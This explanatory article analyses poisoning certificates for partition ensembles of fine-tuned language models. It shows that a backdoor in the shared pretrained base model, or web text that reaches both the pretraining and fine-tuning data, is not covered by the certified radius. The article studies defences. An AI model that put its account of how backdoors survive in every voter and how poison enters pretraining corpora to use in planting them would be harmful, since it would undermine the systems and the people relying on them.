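# What poisoning certificates for fine-tuned ensembles guarantee when all members share one pretrained model

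## Partition ensembles and the pretrained model they share

A partition ensemble is a defence against data poisoning, an attack in which someone corrupts a machine-learning model by tampering with its training data. The defender splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned example is in only one part and can corrupt only one model, so the defender can use the vote counts to prove that a given answer would survive a certain number of poisoned examples. When the members are language models, they usually all start as copies of one pretrained model, which somebody else built from data the defender never saw. The proof covers only poisoning of the data the defender split, not anything already in the pretrained model.

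### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers train most language models in stages. In pretraining, they train a model on an enormous body of text to do a generic task, such as predicting a missing word from the words around it. This requires no labelling because the text supplies the answers. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training the resulting weights (the numbers that determine what the model computes) on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined the term "foundation model" for a pretrained model on which many others are built. The base model of a partition ensemble is the pretrained model, including its weights, from which every member starts.

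According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading language models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while later training uses far smaller datasets. Hardly anyone can afford to pretrain five models so that they can vote. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same components, treats sharing as inherent to the economics of foundation models, which cost so much that the expense has to be spread over many uses.

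A popular fine-tuning method makes the sharing quite literal. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, proposed to freeze the base weights and train only a small addition to them. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the base model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it by

W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is tiny compared with d and k. For an input x the layer now computes W₀x + BAx. Training changes A and B and never touches W₀. In GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, d is 12,288, so a square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries; with r = 4, the matching A and B have about 98,000 between them. B starts at zero, which means that at the first step of training the adapted model is exactly the base model.

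Sharing one base model through LoRA saves a lot of storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes, while a hundred LoRA versions would take about 354 gigabytes, of which 350 are a single copy of the base model. Thinking Machines found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the developer got a few details right. LoRA therefore suits a partition ensemble, whose members each see only a fraction of an already modest dataset. The ensemble then runs on one set of base weights, plus a small set of added weights for each member.

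The update BA can counteract part of what W₀ computes, so a model's behaviour can change even when its base weights are frozen. Full fine-tuning may alter every weight, but each member still starts from the same pretrained weights.

### Where poison can enter

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as an attack during the training stage. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and developers usually notice because accuracy drops. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, which NIST lists as the first backdoor attack, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. The classifier learned to associate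 the patch with that class and afterwards assigned any image with the patch to it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates backdoors from attacks that act on the training data alone, because a backdoor requires the attacker to act both in training, to plant it, and in use, to present the trigger.

For a model that goes through pretraining and then fine-tuning, the place where the poison enters matters as much as its content.

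Attackers can poison pretraining data because developers gather much of it from public websites, which strangers write and sometimes take over. Filtering out a few bad documents at that scale is very hard. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found in its experiments that the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the corpus, so a larger corpus did little to dilute their effect. The same held for poisoned fine-tuning data. A count of examples, the unit that partition ensembles use, therefore seems a sensible way to measure an attacker's effort.

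An attacker can also tamper with the pretrained weights, or build a malicious model and offer it for download. NIST classifies this as model poisoning and treats it as a supply-chain problem, since developers commonly build on third-party models.

The remaining entry point is the fine-tuning data, which may come from customers, contractors or large groups of paid raters. Any of them could add poisoned examples.

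Poisoned pretraining data and tampered weights look alike to a developer who downloads a base model, because both reach the developer as a file of weights before fine-tuning begins. The developer handles only the fine-tuning data directly, so that is the only data the developer can split.

### Five voters, five shards

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the defence in the form that later work builds on. For example, a bank might have a thousand labelled examples for fine-tuning a model to mark payments "approve" or "review". A hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, assigns each example to one of five shards of about two hundred. (For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values.) The rule must depend only on the example itself. Otherwise, an attacker could insert one example that moves others to different shards, spreading the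 damage across shards.

The bank then trains one model on each shard. Each of these models is a voter, and the most-voted output wins.

Suppose four voters label a payment "review" and one labels it "approve", a margin of three votes. If an attacker had inserted one example into the fine-tuning data, whatever its content, it would have landed in one shard and affected only one voter. At worst, that voter would switch, and the payment would still go to review by three votes to two. Two examples inserted into different shards could switch two voters and change the result to "approve". The certified radius for this payment is therefore one, meaning that the result is guaranteed to stay the same if one example is inserted or deleted, but not if two are.

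Levine and Feizi count altering an existing example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the hash function may assign the new version to a different shard. A certificate with a radius of one therefore does not cover an alteration.

A certificate generalises this argument and is proved for one input at a time. It guarantees that the ensemble's output on that input stays the same whatever examples an attacker adds or removes, as long as their number stays within the radius. Nobody has to detect the poison or guess what it looks like, which is a major advantage over defences that search for suspicious data. But the certified output may be wrong. If four of five voters misjudge a payment because it is a hard case, the certificate applies equally to their wrong answer.

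The size of the radius depends on the task. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs, they certified at least half against nine such changes.

### Common-mode failure

Engineers used voting among redundant parts long before machine-learning researchers adopted voting. A critical system may carry three units instead of one, so that two healthy units outvote a faulty one. If the units fail independently, two that each fail once in a thousand trials fail together only once in a million. This calculation doesn't hold for a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly redundant parts at once. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version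 Programming* (1986), cite an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a vote of their outputs. Supporters expected the programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this on 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and eighteen by students at the University of California, Irvine, all written from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out common faults. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference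 program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, we would expect only about 126 such inputs given the individual failure rates, roughly a tenth of the observed number. The test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

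About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong at the limited precision the task required. Having programmers at two universities some two thousand miles apart did not help much, since in a preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both. The specification does not seem to have caused the common faults, because earlier use had removed its ambiguities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard and that people make similar mistakes there.

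Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence failed for this one application, and that predictions that assume it may be too optimistic. Supporters of N-version programming objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that nobody had shown this by measurement, and that a NASA-led study of 20 further programs had also rejected independence. The reply also reports that a single program failed on average 0.0007 of the time and a voting group of three 0.00004, an improvement of about seventeenfold. The group's failure rate was still around forty times worse than independent programs with the same individual records would have given.

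In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment by giving AI coding agents the same specification and admitting 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times, so voting worked very well against errors made by only one program. It could not remove errors that programs shared, such as computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, a mistake many of the programs made.

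Voting improves reliability less when the voters share an origin. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems, then combined the solutions by voting. Groups of three achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the solutions in a group came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. These numbers do not transfer to a partition ensemble, because they measure accidental errors in code from models that had not been fine-tuned on separate shards.

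### One base model behind all five voters

Unlike N-version programming, the certificate does not need failures to be statistically independent, so an experiment that refutes independence does not contradict it. Even if its five voters all make the same mistakes without any poisoning, one inserted example still reaches at most one of them. The lesson that carries over from N-version programming is to ask what else all the voters have in common.

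In the bank example, all five voters start from the same base model. Suppose that whoever prepared this model planted a backdoor that makes it answer "approve" for any payment carrying a certain phrase, and that the bank's thousand fine-tuning examples are all clean. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning in all five voters, a payment with the phrase gets five votes for "approve" and none for "review". This is the widest margin five voters can produce, so the certificate for the attacker's answer has a radius of two, the highest available.

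The outcome depends on the survival share, the fraction of voters that still show the backdoor after fine-tuning. If three of five show it, the backdoor wins the vote. If two of five do, "review" still wins three to two as long as the other three voters are all correct, but the backdoor has used up the margin meant to absorb other attacks. The certified radius is then zero, and one poisoned fine-tuning example in the right shard could change the result.

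Bommasani and colleagues warned in general terms that foundation models create "single points of failure" and that every adapted model inherits the base model's defects. Some adapted models may not inherit a backdoor, because fine-tuning might remove it, but NIST cites experiments in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning. How often they persist, and in how many voters at once, has to be measured because the proof does not establish it.

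In the bank's case, the certificate is still literally true, because no two insertions or deletions in the fine-tuning data would have changed the decision to approve. But all five votes depend on the same file of pretrained weights, which is not in any shard, so the question is what the certificate still guarantees.

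## Reading the certificate: what the proof holds fixed

The bank's five-member ensemble had a certified radius of one when four members voted "review", and a radius of two when a backdoor in the base model made all five vote "approve". Both radii follow from the same theorem. Its proof is short enough to go through in full, and it shows where the count leaves out the base model.

### The theorem and its proof

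Let T be the fine-tuning set and k the number of voters. The hash function splits T into k shards, D₁ to D_k. A training procedure f turns each shard into a voter, and f(Dᵢ, x) is voter i's output for input x. Let n_c be the number of voters that output c. The possible outputs are numbered, and the ensemble returns the one with the most votes, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie.

For the winning output c, Levine and Feizi define the certified radius as

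ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all rival outputs c′. The term 1[c′ < c] equals one if the rival has the lower number, and would therefore win a tie, and zero otherwise. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. According to the theorem, if at most ρ insertions and deletions turn T into another fine-tuning set U, the ensemble fine-tuned on U also returns c for x.

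The tie-break term matters when the vote is close. If ten voters split six to four, one voter switching to the rival produces a tie. If ties go to the original winner, the output does not change and the radius is (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If ties go to the rival, the formula gives (6 − 4 − 1)/2 = 0.5, which rounds down to zero.

The proof goes like this:

1. Insert or delete one example. The hash function looks only at the example itself, so one shard changes and no other example moves. After ρ insertions and deletions, at most ρ shards differ from the originals.
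2. The training procedure is deterministic, so an identical shard produces an identical voter, which casts an identical vote on x. At most ρ votes can therefore differ.
3. A voter that switches takes at most one vote from c and gives at most one to a given rival c′. The lead of c over c′ shrinks by at most 2ρ.
4. By the definition of ρ, the original lead over every rival was at least 2ρ + 1[c′ < c]. After the changes, c is still level with or ahead of every rival that would lose a tie, and at least one vote ahead of every rival that would win one. The ensemble returns c.

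Since an edit counts as a deletion plus an insertion, a radius of ten covers ten inserted examples but only five edited ones.

The proof does not require T to be clean. Suppose the bank's fine-tuning set already contains poison, and the attacker made at most ρ insertions and deletions. The clean set is then one of the sets U that the theorem covers, so an ensemble fine-tuned on clean data would have returned the same output. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress this point in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, which extends such certificates from labels to generated text. The bank can therefore compute the radius from the data it has.

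The count is also pessimistic. It allows for a single example making a voter choose any output, which may be far from true of a voter trained on hundreds of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation for each voter. The method computes how many labels in a voter's shard an attacker would have to change to switch its vote, then searches for the smallest total number of label changes that alters the result. Suppose twenty voters agree, ties go to their answer, and each voter needs at least three changed labels to switch. An attacker must switch eleven voters, which takes at least 33 changed labels, so the radius is at least 32 instead of ten.

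On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the method with ten shards tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median than the standard count did with 1,000 shards. The result covers only label changes, and the main experiments used idealised, infinitely wide networks for which the calculation is exact. Still, it shows that the ordinary radius is a lower bound on how much poison in the shards an ensemble can withstand. There is no upper or lower bound for poison in the base model.

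### The base model inside the training procedure

The theorem begins by fixing f. When Levine and Feizi trained one network per shard in their main experiments, f was an ordinary training run with a preset random seed. In a fine-tuned ensemble, f starts from the base weights, so it makes sense to write them out. Call them W. Voter i's output is then

f(W, Dᵢ, x).

When the attacker changes the fine-tuning set T into U, at most ρ shards change. Every voter whose shard is unchanged also starts from the same pretrained model W, so it casts the same vote as before. The proof requires only that W stay fixed, so it holds for every possible W, including one with a backdoor.

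The ensemble's output is g(W, T, x), where W is the pretrained weights, T is the fine-tuning data and x is the input. The theorem guarantees that g(W, U, x) = g(W, T, x) for every fine-tuning set U within the radius. A bank worried about the supplier of its pretrained model would want to compare g(W, T, x) with g(W*, T, x), where W* is the weights it would have received if nobody had tampered with them. The proof doesn't make this comparison because it holds W fixed. The pretrained weights affect the radius because they affect the votes, but the radius measures only how far the fine-tuning data can change without changing the output.

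Several other things must stay fixed along with W. Neural-network training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples and the starting values of one of LoRA's two added matrices. Levine and Feizi sort each shard before training and use the shard's number as the random seed, so that the same shard always yields the same voter. The code they built on rescaled every image with constants computed from the entire training set, so one inserted image would have slightly changed the constants for every voter. Levine and Feizi instead computed the constants separately for each shard.

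The same leak can occur on a larger scale in fine-tuning. If a developer tries several learning rates and keeps the one that scores best on the pooled fine-tuning data, one inserted example could in principle change which rate is chosen, and so change every voter. Choosing between two base models in this way also breaks the condition. For the proof to hold, the developer has to make these choices using data that the attacker cannot reach.

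Levine and Feizi also proposed a version in which all voters use features that one network learned from the entire training set without labels. Each voter is then trained using only the labels in its own shard. The theorem for this version covers only changed labels, because it assumes that the unlabelled examples are trustworthy. An attacker who could insert an image might alter the shared features and thereby all the votes. A shared base model plays the same role as those features, so a certificate for fine-tuned voters needs a similar assumption that the attacker cannot alter the base model.

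Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training record can affect the resulting model, offers a close parallel. *Position* (2022) examines the common practice of pretraining on public data without this limit and applying the limit only while fine-tuning on private data. Like the poisoning certificate, the privacy guarantee then concerns the fine-tuning data and takes the pretrained weights as given. The paper warns against judging this approach on benchmarks where the public and private data are very similar, such as CIFAR-10 after pretraining on CIFAR-100, because real private data may look quite unlike anything public.

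### Twenty voters and one backdoor

Suppose the bank moves from five voters to twenty, keeps two possible outputs, and resolves ties as "review". A payment contains the attacker's trigger phrase. The correct output is "review", the backdoor's output is "approve", and every voter without the backdoor answers correctly. The fine-tuning data is clean.

| Voters that keep the backdoor | Votes for "review" | Votes for "approve" | Ensemble's output | Certified radius |
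|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | review | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | review | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | review | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | review, by the tie rule | 0 |
| 11 | 9 | 11 | approve | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | approve | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | approve | 9 |

With no backdoor, the radius is ten, because an attacker who switches ten of the twenty voters only produces a tie, which "review" wins. If the backdoor survives in eight voters, the vote is twelve to eight, so two well-placed poisoned examples produce a tie and a third would change the result. Each voter that keeps the backdoor lowers the radius by one, the same amount that a successful poisoned example in that voter's shard would use up. But an attacker who poisons shards has to place at least one example in each, whereas a single backdoored base model reaches all twenty voters.

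If all twenty keep the backdoor, "approve" wins unanimously. The radius is (20 − 0 − 1)/2 = 9.5, rounded down to nine, where the 1 is subtracted because ties now count against the winner. The certificate now guarantees the attacker's answer, even against the bank's own repairs. The theorem covers insertions of any content, so the bank could not change the output to "review" by adding nine examples to the fine-tuning set, however well chosen.

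The best and worst rows both show a unanimous vote and a radius at or near the maximum, so a bank that doesn't know the right answer can't use the certificate to tell them apart. A high radius is evidence that the voters agree, and a shared backdoor is one possible reason they agree.

The table understates the risk to the ensemble in one respect, because it has only two outputs. With a third output, "reject", the backdoored voters may not need a majority, since they all choose the attacker's output while the other voters can disagree about a hard case. For example, if eight of the twenty voters keep the backdoor and the other twelve split seven to five between "review" and "reject", "approve" wins with eight votes.

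### An input and the same input with a trigger

A certificate applies to only one input. Suppose the bank computes a radius of ten for an ordinary payment and somebody then adds the trigger phrase to it. The ensemble now receives a different x, so all the votes may change, and the old radius does not cover the new result.

The bank can compute a new certificate for the payment with the phrase in it. But that certificate compares the outputs of differently fine-tuned ensembles on the same altered payment. It does not compare the altered payment with the original. An attacker with a backdoor changes both the training data and the input, and the theorem covers only the change to the training data.

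Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, add a guarantee about the input. For each input x they define a set π(x) of all the versions that an attacker could make of it, for example by altering up to a certain number of pixels. A separate verification method then examines each voter and tries to prove that its vote is the same for every version in π(x). If it can't, the voter abstains. Let N₁ be the number of voters that provably stay with the winning output, N₂ the number that provably stay with the runner-up, and N₃ the number of abstentions. The radius becomes

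⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is one if the runner-up would win a tie and zero otherwise. To see why, consider an attacker who has both a trigger and r poisoned examples. In the worst case the trigger sends all the abstaining voters to the runner-up and the poison sends r more. That leaves N₁ − r votes against N₂ + N₃ + r, and the winner is safe as long as it stays ahead or wins the tie.

For example, if nineteen of twenty voters choose "review" and one chooses "approve", the ordinary radius is (19 − 1)/2 = 9. If verification fails for three of the nineteen, the PECAN radius is (16 − 1 − 3)/2 = 6. A PECAN radius of zero still guarantees that no trigger in π(x) can change the output on its own, though a trigger together with one poisoned example might. If the numerator is negative, there is no guarantee even against a trigger alone.

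An experiment on malware detection shows why the second guarantee is needed. Zhang and colleagues altered 0.1% of the training examples to plant a backdoor, then changed three features of each malicious test file so that it would pass as harmless. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 67% of the time. Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 shards lowered the rate to 34%, and PECAN lowered it to 2%.

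The errors behind the 34% came from the three altered features, not from the poisoning. Zhang and colleagues had the ensemble abstain whenever its radius was too small to cover the poisoning they had carried out. The theorem applies to the remaining files, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have given the same wrong outputs. The certificate does not rule out errors caused by altered features alone.

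PECAN checks the finished voter, so the check applies to a weakness however it arose, including a backdoor inherited from the base model. If π(x) allows the trigger and a voter responds to it, no sound method can prove that the voter's output stays the same, so the voter has to abstain. Twenty voters with the same backdoor would all abstain, and PECAN would give no certificate, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation would report a radius of nine for the attacker's answer.

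On clean files in the malware experiment, however, PECAN abstained 56% of the time and was right 42% of the time, while an undefended model was right on 98%. PECAN also protects only against changes within π(x), so a set that allows three altered features does not cover an extra phrase in a text. Verification is also slow. One of the stronger methods took 42 minutes to verify a single small image across a hundred image classifiers, which are tiny compared with language models. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems for certified text generation.

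### Independent and shared survival

In the twenty-voter table, the number of voters that keep the backdoor is given. Before fine-tuning, a developer can at best estimate the probability that the backdoor survives in any one voter. That probability is not enough to predict the vote, which also depends on whether the voters tend to keep or lose the backdoor together.

Assume first that each voter keeps the backdoor with probability 0.4, independently of the rest. The attacker needs at least eleven of twenty votes, and the chance of getting them is

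Σ C(20, j) · 0.4ʲ · 0.6²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 11 to 20,

which comes to about 13%. Here C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of twenty. With 500 voters the attacker needs 251, but the expected number of survivors is 200 and the standard deviation only about eleven. The attacker's chance falls to roughly three in a million.

A larger ensemble does not help if the backdoor usually survives fine-tuning. If it survives in each member with probability 0.7, the attacker wins a majority vote of 20 members about 95% of the time, and a vote of 500 practically always.

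Now suppose one common cause determines every vote. Perhaps all the voters are trained with the same learning rate and number of steps, and this recipe leaves the backdoor intact in all of them or in none. If it leaves the backdoor intact with probability 0.4, the attacker wins with probability 0.4, regardless of the number of voters.

| Probability that a voter keeps the backdoor | How survival varies | Attacker wins with 20 voters | Attacker wins with 500 voters |
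|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | independently | 13% | 0.0003% |
| 0.4 | one common cause | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | independently | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.7 | one common cause | 70% | 70% |

In both rows for 0.4, the average survival share is 40%. A developer therefore can't tell from an average over many experiments whether adding voters will make the ensemble safer. The developer has to fine-tune whole ensembles and record how many voters in each keep the backdoor.

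Real ensembles probably lie between the two extremes. Let p be the probability of survival in one voter, N the number of voters and ρ the correlation between any two of them (this ρ is unrelated to the certified radius). The variance of the survival share is

p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses for correct answers in a vote. When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. When ρ is positive, it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. For 500 voters and p = 0.4, the standard deviation of the survival share is about two percentage points if the voters are independent and about sixteen if their correlation is only 0.1.

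According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N voters with correlation ρ give the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty voters are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and 500 are equivalent to about ten.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, a 2026 analysis of votes with correlated errors, models each voter's result as depending on a hidden score, which combines a factor common to all voters with the voter's own noise. Adding voters averages out the noise but not the common factor, so some risk of a wrong majority remains however many voters there are. If we apply this model to backdoors with p = 0.4, an attacker beats an unlimited number of voters 21% of the time when the correlation between the hidden scores is 0.1, and 36% of the time when it is 0.5.

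Measured correlations between language models are often far above 0.1, at least for ordinary mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* found values between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from a single model, so even an unlimited number of them is worth fewer than two independent answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly when two models share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

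The errors in these studies are accidental, and fine-tuning might remove a backdoor from one voter but not another for unrelated reasons. Still, the voters in a partition ensemble have more in common than the models in most of these studies. They start from identical weights, usually follow one training recipe, and receive statistically similar shards from the hash function. Levine and Feizi gave each voter its own random seed to make the outputs less correlated, but this had no large or consistent effect on individual voters' accuracy or on the median radius. Assuming independence would be optimistic for a backdoor in the base model, and a developer who relies on that assumption should have measurements to support it.

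### One document in both datasets

The discussion so far assumes that the base weights are fixed, though possibly compromised. This assumption suits an attacker who can reach only the fine-tuning data, or one who tampered with the base model and did nothing afterward, but not someone who publishes text on the web, where base model developers and the people who assemble fine-tuning sets both collect material.

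Let P be the pretraining corpus and W(P) the weights that result from it. Voter i's output is now

f(W(P), Dᵢ, x).

Suppose the attacker publishes one document, and it ends up in both P and T. The copy in T changes one shard, which the proof allows, but the copy in P also changes W(P), the weights every voter starts from. The nineteen voters whose shards are unchanged may then vote differently. The proof relies on identical shards producing identical votes, so it fails in this case.

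An ensemble method that deliberately reuses data makes it possible to see the size of the damage. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, give each example to d voters out of a total of kd. They show that one inserted example can reduce the winner's lead, measured as a share of all votes, by at most

(1/k) · (1 + a − b),

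where a and b are the shares of the winner and the rival among the d voters that use the example. If k is large, each example reaches a small fraction of the ensemble and the loss is small. Wang and colleagues even obtain somewhat larger certificates than Deep Partition Aggregation, because they can count which votes an example is able to change.

When k is one, every example reaches every voter. The difference a − b is then the ensemble's whole lead, so the possible loss is the lead plus one. That loss would bring the lead to −1, meaning that all the votes have gone to the rival, whether the original vote was narrow or unanimous. The certified radius is therefore zero when measured in published documents that can enter both datasets.

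The original certificate is still true of T with W held constant. But the bank probably wanted to know how many documents an attacker would need to publish, and the certificate no longer gives that number.

Such overlap between datasets exists in practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, lists the contents of its midtraining data, a mix of about 100 billion tokens used between the main pretraining stage and fine-tuning. The mix includes 1.45 million documents from Tulu 3 SFT and 14.8 million from Flan, both collections of instructions with answers for fine-tuning. It also includes over 100 million documents with questions and answers derived from Reddit posts. The preceding model's report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also lists Flan, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The developers of Olmo 3 included instruction data to prepare the model for fine-tuning,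 and neither list is evidence that any of it is poisoned. But anyone who fine-tuned twenty voters from Olmo 3 on shards of Tulu 3 would be splitting data that had already influenced the weights of all twenty.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up in a pretraining corpus. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. Of about 182,000 sampled pages, 3.4% had comment sections. About 72% of the inserted comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to discard low-quality text. Multiplying these figures gives an inclusion rate of 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to pretrain Olmo 3.

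In the proof's worst case, one document could change every vote, but no experiment has shown this happening. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. A certified radius of 300 would not show that an ensemble is safe from such an attack, because the radius counts examples that affect one voter each, while the 250 documents act together on the weights that all the voters share.

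The bank also cannot repair the problem by filtering its fine-tuning data afterwards. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a harmless version of this difficulty in a Tamil language model, where some benchmark text had remained in the pretraining data. The developers could keep such text out of each fine-tuning run, but every later version of the model was still built on a base model trained on it. The bank can instead remove fine-tuning examples that also occur in the pretraining corpus, if the corpus is public, or use examples that people wrote after the base model's release. Examples written after the release cannot have influenced the base model's weights, so W is constant for them.

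### Rewriting a certificate

Ghitu and Wicker used LoRA to fine-tune 500 voters to call external software tools, such as a payment service. They divided 50,000 training examples into shards of 100. The base model was OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had some instruction training. They report that an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set, to compromise the tool call in the median test case.

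This is a correct summary of a strong result, but a reader in a hurry could easily take too much from it. "Training set" means the 50,000 fine-tuning examples and excludes everything that OLMo-2-1B-Instruct had learned from before. The number 249 is the smallest attack that the proof fails to exclude, so it tolerates 248 insertions or deletions, or 124 edits. And since 249 is a median, some test prompts have a lower figure. With the base model named and the conditions included, the claim would read:

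The guarantee is for the published weights of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, whether or not they contain a backdoor, and depends on the assumption that no change to the 50,000 fine-tuning examples would have altered those weights. Under that assumption, for at least half of the test prompts, exactly as written and with no trigger added, it would have taken at least 249 insertions and deletions among the examples to make the ensemble switch to a different valid tool call.

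## What voters share in published systems, and what sharing buys

The rewritten claim about Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble mentions only the base weights as shared by all 500 voters. In most ensembles, the voters share more than base weights. A developer can find the shared parts by tracing the data from its source to the final vote and listing every file, number and program that more than one voter uses.

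### Listing the shared parts

For each item on the list, the ordinary voting proof depends on whether the item could change if someone added one example to the fine-tuning data and the developer reran everything. If the item would stay the same, the proof holds for that version of it, and the certificate's budget does not count tampering with the item. If the item could change, a single poisoned example might affect every voter through it, and the proof fails.

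| Shared part | Could one added example change it? | Does the budget count tampering with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | No, unless the example was also in the pretraining data | No |
| Tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens | Not if it came with the base model | No |
| Frozen layers | No, they are base weights that fine-tuning leaves alone | No |
| Features learned from all the data without labels | Yes, though a changed label could not | Only changes to labels |
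| Settings tuned on the pooled data | Yes | No, and the proof fails |
| Filter trained on the pooled data | Yes | No, and the proof fails |
| Reward model trained on the pooled data | Yes | No, and the proof fails |
| Filter or reward model from elsewhere | No | No |

If a shared item breaks the proof, the developer can usually repair it by choosing that item with separate, trusted data or by building one for each shard. Shared settings are easy to overlook. For example, Ghitu and Wicker optimised the learning rate, the numerical precision of the weights and a LoRA scaling factor for each base model they aligned. Their certificates assume that they would have made the same choices whatever an attacker did to the fine-tuning data.

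A filter that applies a fixed rule to one example at a time, such as a length limit, does no harm, because one added example still affects only one shard. But removing near-duplicates requires comparing examples, so a new one might cause removals in several shards.

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, then train the language model to get high scores from it. If all the voters share one reward model, a poisoned comparison could in principle affect every voter, even if the developer splits the prompts among them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids this because it trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

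### Shared features and changed labels

Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised Deep Partition Aggregation, in which voters share features, illustrates the benefit of sharing, though its certificate covers only changed labels. On CIFAR-10, its median radius with 1,000 voters was 392 label flips. Without shared features, the best median radius was nine insertions or deletions, with 50 voters.

These two numbers count different changes to the data. A label flip changes the label of an image already in the data, while an insertion can add any image with any label. A radius of 392 flips doesn't cover even one inserted image, because a new image could change the features every voter uses.

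Converting in the other direction depends on the hash function. The general theorem counts a label flip as a deletion plus an insertion, so a radius of nine would cover only four flips. But the hash function that Levine and Feizi used for images ignores the label, so a relabelled image stays in the same shard and can affect only one voter. A radius of nine therefore covers nine flips, and the comparison in flips is 392 against nine.

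Much of the gap comes from the number of voters. With 50 voters, the median radius is 25 with shared features, the maximum possible for that many voters, and nine without them. With 1,000 voters and no shared features, each voter learns from only about 50 images. Individual voters are then right 23% of the time and the ensemble 45%, which is too low for a median radius to exist. With shared features, 1,000 voters are individually right 76% of the time and the ensemble 89%.

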